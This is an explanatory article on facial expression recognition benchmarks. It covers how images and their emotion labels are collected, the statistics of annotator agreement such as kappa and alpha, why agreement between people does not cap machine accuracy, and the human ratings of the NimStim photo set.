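# Human agreement on facial expression images as a ceiling for machine recognition

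## Photographs of expressions and what counts as a correct answer

Facial expression recognition is the task of naming the emotion that a face appears to show. Psychologists since Darwin have studied how people do this, mostly by asking them to label pictures, and computer scientists write programs that attempt the same task with photographs or videos. To test a program, researchers run it on a fixed set of images and compare its answers with people's answers. The images, people's answers and the scoring rule make up a benchmark. People often disagree about which emotion a face shows, which makes it hard to decide which answer should count as correct.

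Ten people labelled face number 34791 in FER+, a collection of some 35,000 small greyscale photographs from the web that Microsoft researchers relabelled in 2016. *Effect of observer's cultural background and masking condition of target face* (Nagata and Okajima, 2024) reprints the votes: five for fear, four for surprise and one for happiness. With votes this divided, it is unclear what score a program should get for answering "surprise".

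The usual rule gives credit only for the majority label, the one that the largest number of annotators chose. *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution* (Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced FER+, tested its programs this way. For this face the majority label is fear, even though only half the annotators chose it. A program that answers "surprise", which four annotators chose, scores zero, as does one that answers "disgust", which none chose. *When Models Disagree with the Majority* (Pandey, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of video benchmarks: if six annotators call a clip neutral and four call it sad, a program that answers "sad" scores no better than one that answers "angry".

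A researcher could instead award points in proportion to the votes, so that an answer with 40 per cent of them scores 0.4, or accept any answer with enough support. Barsoum and colleagues tried something like the second rule when training one of their networks, treating every emotion with more than 30 per cent of the votes as an acceptable target. Under that rule, fear and surprise would both be accepted for this face. The same answer to the same photograph can therefore score 0, 0.4 or 1, depending on the rule the researcher chooses.

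### Where the images and their labels come from

The oldest kind of image set consists of posed photographs. *Coding Facial Expressions with Gabor Wavelets* (Lyons, Kamachi and Gyoba, 2020), a text that goes back to a 1998 conference paper, describes a small and well-documented example, the Japanese Female Facial Expression set (JAFFE). Ten women tied back their hair, sat under even lighting and photographed themselves while looking towards the camera through a semi-reflective plastic sheet. They posed happiness, sadness, surprise, anger, disgust, fear and a neutral face, making three or four attempts at each, for 219 images in all. Each image is labelled with the expression the woman was trying to show, so the label was set before any viewer looked at the picture.

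Posing instructions differ more than one would guess from the photographs. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn’t Making It*, found that two-thirds of the face perception studies published in psychology and neuroscience between 2000 and 2020 used pictures from just four sources, nearly all posed. For two of the four, Paul Ekman's photographs and the Radboud Faces Database, the makers told posers which parts of the face to move and never mentioned an emotion. The instruction for disgust begins "Wrinkle your nose, let your lips part". For the other two, the Karolinska set and NimStim, the makers named an emotion and let posers decide how to show it. The match between expression and label therefore depends on a researcher's view of which movements belong to which emotion in the first method, and on the poser's view in the second. Dawel and colleagues object that both methods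 produce exaggerated, uniform expressions unlike the ones people see in daily life.

To build AffectNet, the largest set of facial expression images from the web when it appeared, Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor (2017) sent 1,250 search phrases in six languages (such as "joyful girl" and "astonished senior") to three search engines and kept more than a million pictures with a face in them. The search phrases can't serve as labels, because annotators called only 4 per cent of the images from searches for fear fearful and almost 29 per cent happy. The labels therefore have to come from people who look at the pictures. The AffectNet team trained twelve annotators at the University of Denver and gave them 450,000 images, with one annotator per image because they had no money or time for more. FER+ instead used cheap crowd workers, with ten labelling each face.

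A third kind of set consists of computer-generated portraits. For *EMONET-FACE*, Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts that specify a person's age, gender and ethnic background along with a cluster of emotion words, and had text-to-image programs generate the portraits. This gives close control over who appears in the set, which web searches do not. The prompt resembles a photographer's instruction to a poser, but the team does not use it as the correct answer. Four psychology experts rated each of the 2,500 portraits in the set's benchmark, and programs have to match those ratings.

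### Label lists, forced choice and graded ratings

Most label lists start from the six basic emotions of Ekman and Wallace Friesen: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Adding neutral makes seven, and FER+ and AffectNet also add contempt, making eight. AffectNet's annotators had three further options: "uncertain", "non-face" for images such as drawings and watermarked pictures, and "none" for expressions not on the list, such as sleepy, bored, confused or ashamed. Without an option like "none", annotators have to give a bored face a label that doesn't fit. The EmoNet-Face taxonomy has 40 categories, including relief, longing and fatigue.

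Annotators usually work by forced choice, meaning they must pick exactly one label from the fixed list. This makes their answers easy to compare with those of the many programs that also pick from a fixed list. *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers* used forced choice for this reason, and had fourteen people label 937 short videos with one of the six basic emotions or "no/other emotion". It cites earlier work finding that the "no/other emotion" option does not change the overall rate at which people pick the intended emotion, and only stops them from agreeing on a wrong label.

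Critics think that asking viewers to choose from a list of emotions inflates their scores. *The Meso-Expression Test (MET)* describes two main criticisms: the list suggests concepts that viewers might not have thought of themselves, and it lets them find the answer by elimination. Someone who sees a cackling face and must choose between amusement, anger, sadness and boredom can rule out the last three with little need to recognise the expression. In *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, the same participants named expressions in their own words and picked a match from a small array. They agreed less when they used their own words, even after the researchers corrected for guessing. Agreement figures therefore depend partly on the list, and 60 per cent agreement is much further above chance with eleven options than with two.

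In a forced choice, a viewer can often pick the "correct" word by elimination, using only valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an expression is) and arousal (how activated or calm it is). Happiness, for instance, is the one plainly pleasant emotion among the basic six, so anyone who can tell that a face is pleasant can find the answer. *Beyond Valence and Arousal* reviews studies in indigenous communities where people labelled faces freely, and reports solid agreement across cultures only on these two quantities.

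Some researchers collect valence and arousal ratings directly. AffectNet's annotators placed each face inside a circle, with valence on the horizontal axis and arousal on the vertical, each running from −1 to +1. Lyons and colleagues had 92 students rate the JAFFE photographs for each basic emotion on five-point scales, then arranged the images so that those with similar ratings lay close together. The same two axes appeared, although the students had not been asked to rate valence or arousal. One axis ran from happy faces to angry and disgusted ones, and the other from surprised to sad.

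Graded ratings of this kind let a viewer report a mixture of emotions, which forced choice does not. Lyons and colleagues wanted them because a posed expression may not be a pure example of any one emotion. But graded ratings also give people more to disagree about. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) prints the four experts' scores for one EmoNet-Face portrait. For relief, they gave 7, 0, 0 and 3 on a scale from 0 (absent) to 7 (maximal).

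A correct answer is also hard to define for valence. If a face has a reference valence of +0.3, answers of +0.7 and −0.1 are equally far off, but only the first has the correct sign, which marks the face as pleasant. Mollahosseini and colleagues therefore report how often the sign is right as well as the size of the error.

### Four reference answers

A program's answer is right or wrong only relative to a reference answer, and researchers have four candidates.

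For a posed photograph, the obvious correct answer is the expression the photographer asked for. This answer is easy to obtain and does not depend on viewers, but posers can fail to produce the expression. Lyons and colleagues left one of their ten women out of the summary figures because her expressions were hard to interpret. They also found that ratings of fear varied more than the rest, and could not tell whether fear is hard to pose or hard to recognise. When a viewer's answer differs from the requested expression, the poser may be at fault. A high score also does not show that viewers can detect emotions, since the posers were mostly not feeling any. Dawel and colleagues argue that what psychologists have long called accuracy on these pictures is consensus. Adams and Weisbuch (2026), in *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research*, add that researchers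 choose photographs by how consistently people label them, so if most people call a face angry, it counts as anger. Choosing photographs this way largely ensures that the posed expression matches the most common answer.

The second candidate for the correct answer is a single annotator's label, which is the only one available for most of AffectNet. It reflects any quirks of that annotator. Two annotators labelled each test image, and they disagreed on 39.3 per cent of them. If one of the two labels matched the original search phrase, the team used that label, which settled 29.5 per cent of the disagreements. For the rest, the team picked one of the two labels at random, so chance decided the reference answer for about 28 per cent of the test images.

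Taking the majority label reduces the effect of individual quirks, but one vote can still decide the result. On face 34791, a single annotator switching from fear to surprise would have reversed it. The label also depends on which group is asked. Nagata and Okajima showed 98 of the FER+ photographs to 17 people in Japan, thirteen of them Japanese and four Chinese, and compared the group's majority labels with those of the FER+ annotators, whom they describe as Western. The two majorities matched on about three-quarters of the faces, and the most common shift was from fear to surprise. Some of that disagreement will be noise, given groups of ten and seventeen, but a benchmark still has to use one group's answer.

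The last possible standard for a correct answer is the person's own report of what they felt. Many people think emotion recognition is about these feelings, but most image sets have no record of them. Nobody asked the people in web photographs what they felt, and generated portraits don't show real people. Dawel and colleagues warn that self-reports can also be biased or lack insight, and people routinely hide anger at a boss behind a smile. Whether faces reveal feelings at all is a separate dispute. Annotators' labels record how a face looks to others, as Pandey and colleagues and Hallmen and colleagues both say of their own data.

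For face 34791, the answer "surprise" is wrong if the standard is the majority label. If the standard is a single annotator's label, the answer is right for the four annotators who chose surprise and wrong for the other six. If the picture were posed and the photographer had asked for surprise, the answer would be right regardless of the annotators' labels. If the standard is what the person felt, and the person was in fact delighted, both "surprise" and the majority label would be wrong, and only the one vote for happiness would be correct.

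Reversals like this have happened. FER+ reuses the photographs from an older set, FER2013, in which each face has a single label. Nagata and Okajima list six faces whose label changed between the two sets. Number 32230 went from surprise to happiness, another from fear to anger, and another from sadness to fear. A program that answers "surprise" for number 32230 is marked right on FER2013 and wrong on FER+.

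### The ceiling idea

AffectNet's two annotators worked independently and without seeing the search phrases. They gave the same label to 60.7 per cent of 36,000 images. If a program matches the labels in such a set on 70 per cent of images, is it better than people at reading faces?

There is a serious argument that a program scoring above 60 per cent on this set has not surpassed people at recognising expressions. Each label is one person's reading of a face, and there is no further fact to check it against. A second person with the same training gives the same picture the same label six times in ten. The natural explanation is that the expression determines the label in roughly that share of cases and leaves it open in the rest. A program that matches the annotator's label in the open cases must be using something other than the face. It may have learned the habits of a dozen annotators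 in Denver, how often they use each word, or traces of the searches used to collect the pictures. The extra points could be reproducible on new images from the same source and still have nothing to do with expressions. On this view, 60 per cent is a human ceiling, the highest score a machine could meaningfully reach, and an "above human" result is evidence of a flaw in the benchmark.

All of this assumes that a second person's reading is the most anyone could get out of the face. Hallmen and colleagues, who score programs against individual experts, do not accept that assumption. They describe human agreement as "a reference, not a ceiling", meaning a score to compare a machine with, which the machine may exceed.

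## How agreement and accuracy are calculated, and what limit they set

Arithmetic partly determines whether agreement between people caps a machine's score. But researchers use "agreement" for several quantities, and a program can score above one and below another on the same images.

### Scoring people against a reference answer

Suppose ten people label the same 100 photographs, and every photograph has a reference answer. Per-image accuracy is the share of people who give the reference answer for one photograph. Annotator accuracy is the share of photographs on which one person gives it:

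per-image accuracy = annotators who gave the reference answer ÷ annotators who labelled the image

annotator accuracy = images on which the person gave the reference answer ÷ images the person labelled

For face 34791, with fear as the reference answer, per-image accuracy is 5/10, or 50 per cent.

If ten people each label the same 100 photographs, the mean accuracy per person equals the mean accuracy per photograph, because both average the same 1,000 answers. However, accuracy can vary much more between photographs than between people, or the reverse. A mean of 80 per cent could come from 80 photographs that everyone gets right and 20 that everyone gets wrong, so that all ten people score exactly 80. It could also come from eight people who get everything right and two who get everything wrong. A program that scores 85 per cent beats all ten people in the first case but only two in the second.

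Researchers often report accuracy separately for each emotion, and this rewards people who overuse a label. Take a set with ten photographs of each of seven posed expressions. Someone who answers "fear" to all 70 gets every fearful face right, so their accuracy for fear is 100 per cent. Psychologists correct for this with the unbiased hit rate:

unbiased hit rate = (correct uses of the label)² ÷ (images with that reference answer × times the person used the label)

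The unbiased hit rate for fear is the share of fearful faces that a person called fearful, multiplied by the share of that person's "fear" answers that were right. Someone who answers "fear" for all 70 faces, of which ten are fearful, scores 10² ÷ (10 × 70), or 0.14. Someone who picks out the ten fearful faces and no others scores 1.

The correction can give the same score to viewers with quite different habits. A viewer who says "fear" four times and is right each time gets 4² ÷ (10 × 4) = 0.40. A viewer who says it sixteen times and is right eight times gets 8² ÷ (10 × 16), which is also 0.40. To tell these two viewers apart, a researcher needs the full table of which answers each viewer gave to which expressions.

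### Agreement between annotators

Pairwise agreement between two annotators is the share of images on which they give the same label, so it needs no reference answer. For a larger group, it is the average over all pairs. The ten annotators of face 34791 form 45 pairs. The five who said fear make ten matching pairs, the four who said surprise make six, and the one who said happiness makes none. So 16 of the 45 pairs match, or 36 per cent, although half the annotators chose the most common label.

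Two people who label at random will also match sometimes. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement. The expected agreement pₑ is how often the two people would match if each used the labels at their usual rates but ignored the faces. To find it, a researcher multiplies the two people's rates for each label and adds up the products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for agreement below chance.

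Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to groups. If n people label an image and nₖ of them choose label k, the agreement on that image is

Σ nₖ(nₖ − 1) ÷ n(n − 1)

For face 34791 this is (5 × 4 + 4 × 3 + 1 × 0) ÷ (10 × 9), the same 36 per cent as before. The average over all images replaces pₒ. For pₑ, the researcher pools every label that anyone gave to any image, squares each label's share of the total and adds up the squares. The rest of the formula is the same. Because it pools the labels, Fleiss' kappa allows different people to label different images, as long as the same number of people label each one.

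### When one label dominates

Kappa can change greatly when one label is much more common than the others, even if raw agreement stays the same. Suppose two raters sort 100 faces into "happy" and "not happy" and agree on 80 of them. Kappa is 0.60 if each rater calls 50 faces happy, but about −0.11 if each calls 90 happy.

| | Half the faces called happy | 90 per cent called happy |
|---|---|---|
| Both say happy | 40 | 80 |
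| Only rater A says happy | 10 | 10 |
| Only rater B says happy | 10 | 10 |
| Both say not happy | 40 | 0 |
| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |

If two raters agree on 80 per cent of faces and each calls half the faces happy, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. If each calls 90 per cent of the faces happy, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The same 80 per cent agreement is then slightly below chance, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11.

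Statisticians treat the combination of high agreement and low kappa as a paradox, but the negative value here reflects a real disagreement. Each rater judged ten faces to be not happy, and the zero in the table shows that they had none of those faces in common. Kappa, at −0.11, is therefore a better summary than 80 per cent of whether people can pick out the rare unhappy faces, while 80 per cent is the right figure for how often a second person would confirm a label in this collection. It seems best to report both, along with how often annotators use each label.

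Kappa also becomes more sensitive to the estimate of chance agreement as that estimate rises. Boguslav and Cohen, in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, list this among kappa's problems and say that kappa becomes very sensitive at a chance agreement of about 0.5. With observed agreement of 0.80, raising the chance estimate from 0.10 to 0.12 lowers kappa from 0.78 to 0.77, while raising it from 0.80 to 0.82 lowers kappa from 0 to −0.11. Boguslav and Cohen add that researchers rarely explain how they estimated chance agreement, so readers often can't tell what a published kappa reflects.

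Raters can often agree by chance when a label is rarely used, which is common in expression sets with long label lists. Hallmen and colleagues report that the experts marked surprise as present in 13 per cent of their EmoNet-Face ratings, making it the rarest of the five emotions on which they agreed most. Two experts who each applied the label at random at that rate would still agree 77 per cent of the time on whether surprise was present.

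A kappa for people and an accuracy for a program are therefore not on the same scale. If people agree on 60 per cent of faces and chance agreement is 25 per cent, their kappa is 0.47. A program that matches one of those people on 55 per cent of faces has an accuracy of 0.55, which is higher than 0.47 even though the program agrees with that person less often than people agree with each other. Researchers who work on language often compare people's kappa with a program's F1, a score that combines the share of a label's cases that the program finds with the share of its answers that are right. Boguslav and Cohen explain that this is legitimate when chance agreement is practically zero, for instance when annotators mark phrases in a long text, because kappa and F1 then coincide. Labelling faces with seven labels doesn't meet that condition, because chance agreement is well above zero.

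### Graded ratings

Neither Cohen's nor Fleiss' kappa distinguishes near misses from large disagreements. If one expert rates relief at 7 and another at 0, that counts as a mismatch, and so does a 4 against a 3. Weighted kappa takes the size of the gap into account. With quadratic weights, the version that Hallmen and colleagues use, it is

κ_w = 1 − (mean squared gap between the two raters on the same image) ÷ (mean squared gap expected by chance)

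Scores of 7 and 0 now count as a gap of 49, and scores of 4 and 3 count as a gap of 1. The expected gap is what a researcher would get by pairing every score from one rater with every score from the other, regardless of image.

When an emotion is rare, weighted kappa mostly measures whether raters agree that the emotion is present, rather than how intense they think it is. Both experts give most faces a 0, and the large penalties come from faces where only one of them sees the emotion. Hallmen and colleagues reach this conclusion about their own data.

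Krippendorff's alpha uses the same idea for any number of raters:

α = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same image, and Dₑ is the average disagreement across all pairs of ratings in the set. Researchers can measure disagreement as the squared difference between graded ratings, or score categories as 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. Suppose two people rate anger on two faces, giving the first 5 and 6 and the second 1 and 1. The squared differences within faces are 1 and 0, so Dₒ is 0.5. The four ratings form six pairs, with squared differences of 1, 16, 16, 25, 25 and 0, so Dₑ is about 13.8. Alpha is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 13.8, or 0.96.

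Alpha can also be calculated when some ratings are missing. A rater who skips an image contributes no pairs for that image, and an image with only one rating is excluded. Like kappa, alpha can fall below zero. It is −0.08 for "interest", one of the forty EmoNet-Face categories, which means that two experts' ratings of the same face differ slightly more than ratings of faces picked at random.

### What researchers report

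*Systematic Review on Interrater Agreement in Facial Emotion Recognition Databases* (Mahmoudi, 2024), a bachelor thesis at Delft University of Technology, reviewed 47 papers. Fleiss' kappa was the most popular measure of agreement, both over the whole period and in recent years. Mahmoudi found no clear correlation between how a dataset represents emotion and its approach to agreement. This is a little surprising, since Fleiss' kappa suits category labels and loses information when ratings are graded.

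In an earlier Delft thesis, *Annotation Practices in Affective Computing*, Backer (2023) looked at how often researchers report agreement for emotion datasets of all kinds, not just facial images. He took 100 highly cited papers published since 2018 and examined the 215 datasets they used, counting a dataset again each time another paper used it. People had labelled 191 of these. In 123 cases, more than one person had labelled at least some of the items, and 73 of those datasets had an agreement figure. These 73 make up 59 per cent of the datasets known to allow an agreement calculation and 38 per cent of all those that people labelled. For another 44, Backer could not find out whether more than one person had labelled the same items.

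SFEW, a set of face images that appears four times in the survey, is one of the cases without an agreement figure. Its makers state that two independent people labelled the data, but not how often they agreed. Backer also looked for datasets whose makers had estimated beforehand how many annotators they would need, and found none.

The reporting rate for faces alone could be higher or lower, because only 47 of the 215 datasets consisted of images, while 89 consisted of text. Backer did all the coding alone, so the survey has no agreement figure of its own. Still, a large share of emotion benchmarks probably have no published human agreement figure to compare a machine against.

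### Why two people's agreement is not a machine's limit

For example, 60 per cent of a large pool of possible annotators might call the face in one photograph fearful, 30 per cent surprised and 10 per cent happy. These shares are written p₁ = 0.6, p₂ = 0.3 and p₃ = 0.1.

If 60% of the pool says an image shows fear, 30% says surprise and 10% says happiness, two people drawn at random both say fear with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, surprise with probability 0.09, and happiness with probability 0.01. They therefore agree with probability 0.46. In general, the probability of agreement is Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the share of the pool that chooses label k.

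A program that always answers "fear" for this face matches a randomly drawn annotator 60 per cent of the time. Always answering "surprise" would match 30 per cent of the time, and switching between the two would score somewhere in between. The best attainable score against one random annotator is therefore the largest share, max(pₖ).

From the outside, a person from the pool looks like a program that answers "fear" 60 per cent of the time, "surprise" 30 per cent and "happiness" 10 per cent. The person's expected score is a weighted average of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and an average can't be larger than the largest number in it. So

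Σ pₖ² ≤ max(pₖ)

The two sides are equal only if every label used has the same share, for example when everyone agrees or the pool splits evenly between two labels. On any other face, the best program matches people more often than people match each other.

There is also a limit on how much more often. The square of the largest share is one of the terms in Σ pₖ², so it can't exceed the whole sum. Taking square roots gives

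max(pₖ) ≤ √(Σ pₖ²)

For this face, the agreement is 0.46, the best attainable accuracy is 0.60, and the square root of the agreement is 0.68. Both inequalities still hold when averaged over a set of images, because the average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average. If two random annotators agree on a share A of the images, the best attainable accuracy against one of them is between A and √A. AffectNet's annotators agreed on 60.7 per cent of images, so the best attainable accuracy is between 61 and 78 per cent.

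The ceiling on a program's accuracy depends on how the disagreement is spread over the images. In one hypothetical set, all the labellers agree on half the faces and split evenly between two labels on the rest. Two people agree on 75 per cent of the images, and the best program also matches one person on 75 per cent. In another set, about 85 per cent of the labellers prefer one label on every face and 15 per cent prefer another. Two people again agree on 75 per cent of the images, but the best program matches one person on about 85 per cent.

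The argument for treating agreement as a ceiling fails because it assumes a set like the first one, where every face is either clear or completely open. In the second set, every face favours one label but leaves some doubt, so a program that scores 82 per cent there may have learned only what most people see. It is reasonable to suspect a flaw above a higher threshold, the average of max(pₖ). A program that reliably beats that average against single annotators must be using information that isn't in the face, or the shares have been estimated badly.

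The belief that agreement between annotators limits how well a program can score is an old one in research on language software. In 2017 Boguslav and Cohen collected six papers that state it outright, but neither they nor a professional literature search service could find a source that establishes it. Some of the statements are more careful, such as Resnik and Lin's, which describes an upper limit on "our ability to measure automated performance". That is a claim about measurement, and it could be true even if programs can score above the agreement between annotators. The search also found 20 systems, in six papers, that did score above it. Their median score was 0.84, and the median agreement was 0.75.

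Boguslav and Cohen argue that these cases aren't noise, because system scores and agreement rise together across the 20 systems, a pattern they wouldn't expect from flukes. This is weak evidence, since picking only the systems that beat agreement would produce some correlation even in random numbers. Several of the comparisons may also use a reference answer that an adjudicator settled, which is easier to match than one annotator's label. The inequality is a better reason to expect such cases.

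*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) used a simulation to test whether agreement between annotators limits how well a model can perform. Two simulated annotators judged items that differed in a single number x, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. Each annotator said yes with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), which is 50 per cent at x = 0 and 88 per cent at x = 2. A simple statistical model learned from 1,000 of their labels, half from each annotator, and then the model and both annotators judged 100 new items. Averaged over 100 repetitions, F1 was 0.67 between the model and the annotators and 0.58 between the two annotators. The corresponding kappa values were about 0.35 and 0.16.

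These numbers almost exactly match the inequality's predictions. Averaged over the bell curve, Σ pₖ² is 0.59 and max(pₖ) is just over 0.67, which correspond to kappas of 0.17 and 0.35. The model does better because it consistently gives the more likely label, while the annotators sometimes give the less likely one. As Richie and colleagues point out, the two simulated annotators follow the same rule, so they are equivalent to one person who labels everything twice. This means that a person's agreement with their own earlier answers isn't a ceiling either.

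People can also exceed pairwise agreement by pooling their answers. On the five EmoNet-Face emotions with the most reliable ratings, Hallmen and colleagues found a weighted kappa of 0.468 between two experts. When they compared the average of three experts' ratings with the fourth expert's, the kappa was 0.563.

### What the inequality assumes

The derivation assumes that annotators are independent, meaning that for a given image, one person's label carries no information about another's. If the second annotator copies the first one's label, they agree 100 per cent of the time on the example face, but the best program still matches them only 60 per cent of the time, so agreement is above the limit. The same can happen if annotators watch a whole video and the program gets one frame, because the annotators share information that the program lacks.

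It also treats them as interchangeable, but real annotators have their own habits. Suppose one would always call the example face fearful and another would always call it surprised. They never agree, yet a program that answers "fear" matches a randomly chosen one of the two half the time. The upper bound fails here, since 0.5 is more than √0. The lower bound still holds. If the two annotators' shares for label k are pₖ and qₖ, they agree with probability Σ pₖqₖ, and the product of two numbers is never larger than the square of their average. So the best program matches the two annotators, on average, at least as often as they match each other.

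Richie and colleagues also tested this case by giving their annotators different thresholds for saying yes and varying how noisy the annotators were. The model outperformed the annotators under a broad range of settings. It did worse than them when their judgments also depended strongly enough on a second number that the model never saw.

max(pₖ) is the score of a program that gives every image its most common label. Real programs have to learn these labels from examples and will often get them wrong, so a program that scores below pairwise agreement may simply be a poor one.

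### The limit depends on the reference answer

If the reference answer is the label that most of the pool would choose, rather than the one random annotator's label used so far, the limit is 100 per cent, however much people disagree. For the example face, a random person gives the majority label, "fear", 60 per cent of the time, while a program that always answers "fear" is right every time.

However, no benchmark has the whole pool's votes. With only three or ten votes per image, the majority can easily fall on the wrong label. If ties are broken at random, the majority label for the example face is fear 68 per cent of the time with three randomly chosen annotators and 84 per cent of the time with ten.

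| Reference answer for the example face | A further person matches it | The best program matches it |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator's label | 46% | 60% |
| Majority of three votes | 49% | 68% |
| Majority of ten votes | 55% | 84% |
| Commonest label in the whole pool | 60% | 100% |

The person in this table did not contribute a vote to the majority; an annotator who did would score higher. Although every row uses the same face and the same people, a program's best possible score ranges from 60 to 100 per cent. A score of 65 per cent would exceed the limit under one standard and fall well below it under another. "Above human agreement" therefore means very little unless the person and the program are scored against the same reference answer.

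A researcher could also have the program predict the whole label distribution instead of a single label. The usual score is cross-entropy, −Σ pₖ log₂ qₖ, where qₖ is the share the program predicts for label k. Lower is better, and predicting the true shares gives the lowest possible score. For the example face, that minimum is about 1.30, while a program that gives each of the three labels a third scores 1.58. Because the minimum is above zero for a face like this one, here too the score needs to be compared with the best attainable value.

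### Estimating the limit from a few votes

For a real image, a researcher has to estimate max(pₖ) from the available votes. Using the largest share of those votes gives an estimate that is too high on average. On the example face, three annotators all agree 24 per cent of the time, split two to one 65 per cent of the time and all disagree 11 per cent of the time. The largest share in these cases is 1, 2/3 and 1/3 respectively, which averages 0.71, while the true value is 0.60. With only one annotator per image, the estimate is always 1.

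*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) shows how much this matters on GoEmotions, a collection of some 58,000 short texts with an average of 3.4 annotators each. The arithmetic is the same for texts as for faces. Inoshita expresses the limit as an error floor, 1 − max(pₖ), which is the share of a random annotator's labels that even the best program would miss. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, the floor is 25.8 per cent when calculated from the raw vote shares and 39.1 per cent after a statistical correction for the small number of votes.

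A standard classifier was wrong on 38.8 per cent of these texts. It could still improve by 13 points according to the raw shares, but according to the corrected shares it is already slightly better than the best possible program.

Some disagreement also comes from annotators' careless mistakes. Inoshita tried to estimate and remove this noise, which lowered the raw floor to 19.7 per cent. Correcting for few votes and correcting for noise can move the estimate in opposite directions, and the two effects can't be fully separated with only three or four annotators per text. Depending on the method, the estimated share of the classifier's errors that were unavoidable ranged from 38 to 103 per cent. Inoshita treats any value over 100 per cent as a warning that the estimate is off, test labels have leaked into training, or the classifier and the limit were measured against different reference answers.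 The only claim that held under every method was that at least about a third of the errors were unavoidable.

I think the number of annotators per image matters in practice for facial expression data. With enough images, two labels per image give an unbiased estimate of pairwise agreement, A, but they can only place the best attainable accuracy between A and √A.

### When there is a true answer that nobody can see

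The reference answers above all come from the annotators. Another approach is to assume that each face has a true label, which annotators sometimes miss, and ask who is closer to it. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) worked out what agreement can reveal under this assumption in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*.

Two annotators who are both right must agree. Their agreement is therefore at least as large as the probability that both are right. Xu and colleagues assume that annotators tend to be right on the same images, or at least not on different ones, so this probability is no smaller than the product of their two accuracies. Averaging over all pairs in a large group gives

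average annotator accuracy ≤ √(average pairwise agreement)

The square root of the agreement rate also limits how accurate people can be on average, but it does not limit a program's accuracy. If people agree on 46 per cent of images, their average accuracy is at most 68 per cent.

Xu and colleagues use a program's agreement with the majority label as a lower bound on its true accuracy. They assume that when the majority label is wrong, the program is more likely to give the true label than any particular wrong one. So if people agree on 46 per cent of images and a program matches the majority on 75 per cent, the program is more accurate than the average person. This comparison doesn't require knowing any true labels. With 1,000 independent images, the chance of overestimating the program's agreement by five points or more is under 1 per cent. Xu and colleagues applied the test to language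 tasks and found that several existing models were very probably more accurate than the average annotator.

For faces, the assumption about the program is the most worrying one. Programs usually learn from labels given by the same kind of annotators who label the test images. If those annotators tend to mistake fear for surprise, the program will learn to make the same mistake, and its agreement with the majority will overstate its accuracy. A researcher can check for this on posed photographs, where the requested expression can stand in for the true label, but not on faces from a web search.

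## The NimStim photographs of posed expressions

NimStim's photographs are posed, so the reference answer for each is the expression the photographer requested. *Do You Match What I Match?*, a 2026 review of studies that use one face-matching task, found NimStim in 11 per cent of samples, second only to Ekman's photographs.

*The NimStim set of facial expressions* (Tottenham, Tanaka and colleagues, 2009) describes 672 colour photographs of 43 professional actors in New York, aged 21 to 30. Twenty-five of the actors were European-American, ten African-American, six Asian-American and two Latino-American. They posed happy, sad, angry, fearful, surprised, disgusted, neutral and calm faces. The calm face is a neutral one with less muscle tension, and the team added it because some viewers, especially children, see a neutral face as slightly negative. Most expressions come in an open-mouthed and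 a closed-mouthed version. Happiness has a third, exuberant version, and only two actors posed surprise with the mouth closed. The team tested every photograph, regardless of how well the actor had posed the expression.

### How 81 people did

The raters were 47 students at a college in the American Midwest, mostly women, and 34 paid volunteers from the New York area, mostly men. None had any training. Each saw the photographs one at a time, in random order and at their own pace, and chose one of the eight expressions or "none of the above". Tottenham and colleagues expected people to mix up calm and neutral, so they accepted either word for either pose.

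On average, 81 per cent of raters identified the posed expression, and the median across photographs was 88 per cent. The paper's discussion gives the average as 79 per cent, and later authors have repeated that figure, but the results by expression are consistent with 81 per cent.

The paper also gives a kappa for each photograph, with a mean of 0.79. This kappa measures agreement between the raters and the pose, not among the raters themselves. For a closed-mouthed fearful face, for instance, the team took all the labels for that actor's seven closed-mouthed photographs, about 567 in all, and recorded whether each face was posed as fear and whether the rater said "afraid". On average, about 38 of 81 raters recognise the fearful face, and raters mistakenly answer "afraid" about six times in total for the other six photographs. Pose and label then match in 91 per cent of cases, against 80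 per cent expected by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.56. The published mean for these faces is 0.54.

| Pose | Correct, mouth closed | Kappa | Correct, mouth open | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 92% | 0.92 | 98% | 0.95 |
| Happy, exuberant | – | – | 86% | 0.88 |
| Neutral | 91% | 0.86 | 82% | 0.83 |
| Calm | 88% | 0.84 | 79% | 0.81 |
| Angry | 84% | 0.78 | 90% | 0.88 |
| Disgusted | 76% | 0.75 | 84% | 0.77 |
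| Sad | 83% | 0.76 | 60% | 0.62 |
| Surprised | 61% (two actors) | 0.62 | 81% | 0.68 |
| Fearful | 47% | 0.54 | 73% | 0.67 |

Kappa is much lower than accuracy for open-mouthed surprise because people overused the label "surprise", applying it to 19 per cent of open-mouthed fearful faces and 13 per cent of exuberant happy ones. For closed-mouthed fearful faces, 29 per cent of answers were "surprise".

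The New York volunteers labelled all the photographs again after a break of about 20 minutes. They repeated their earlier answer 84 per cent of the time, with rates from 98 per cent for open-mouthed happy faces to 68 per cent for closed-mouthed fearful ones. Tottenham and colleagues did not use kappa here because the answers varied too little for it to work properly.

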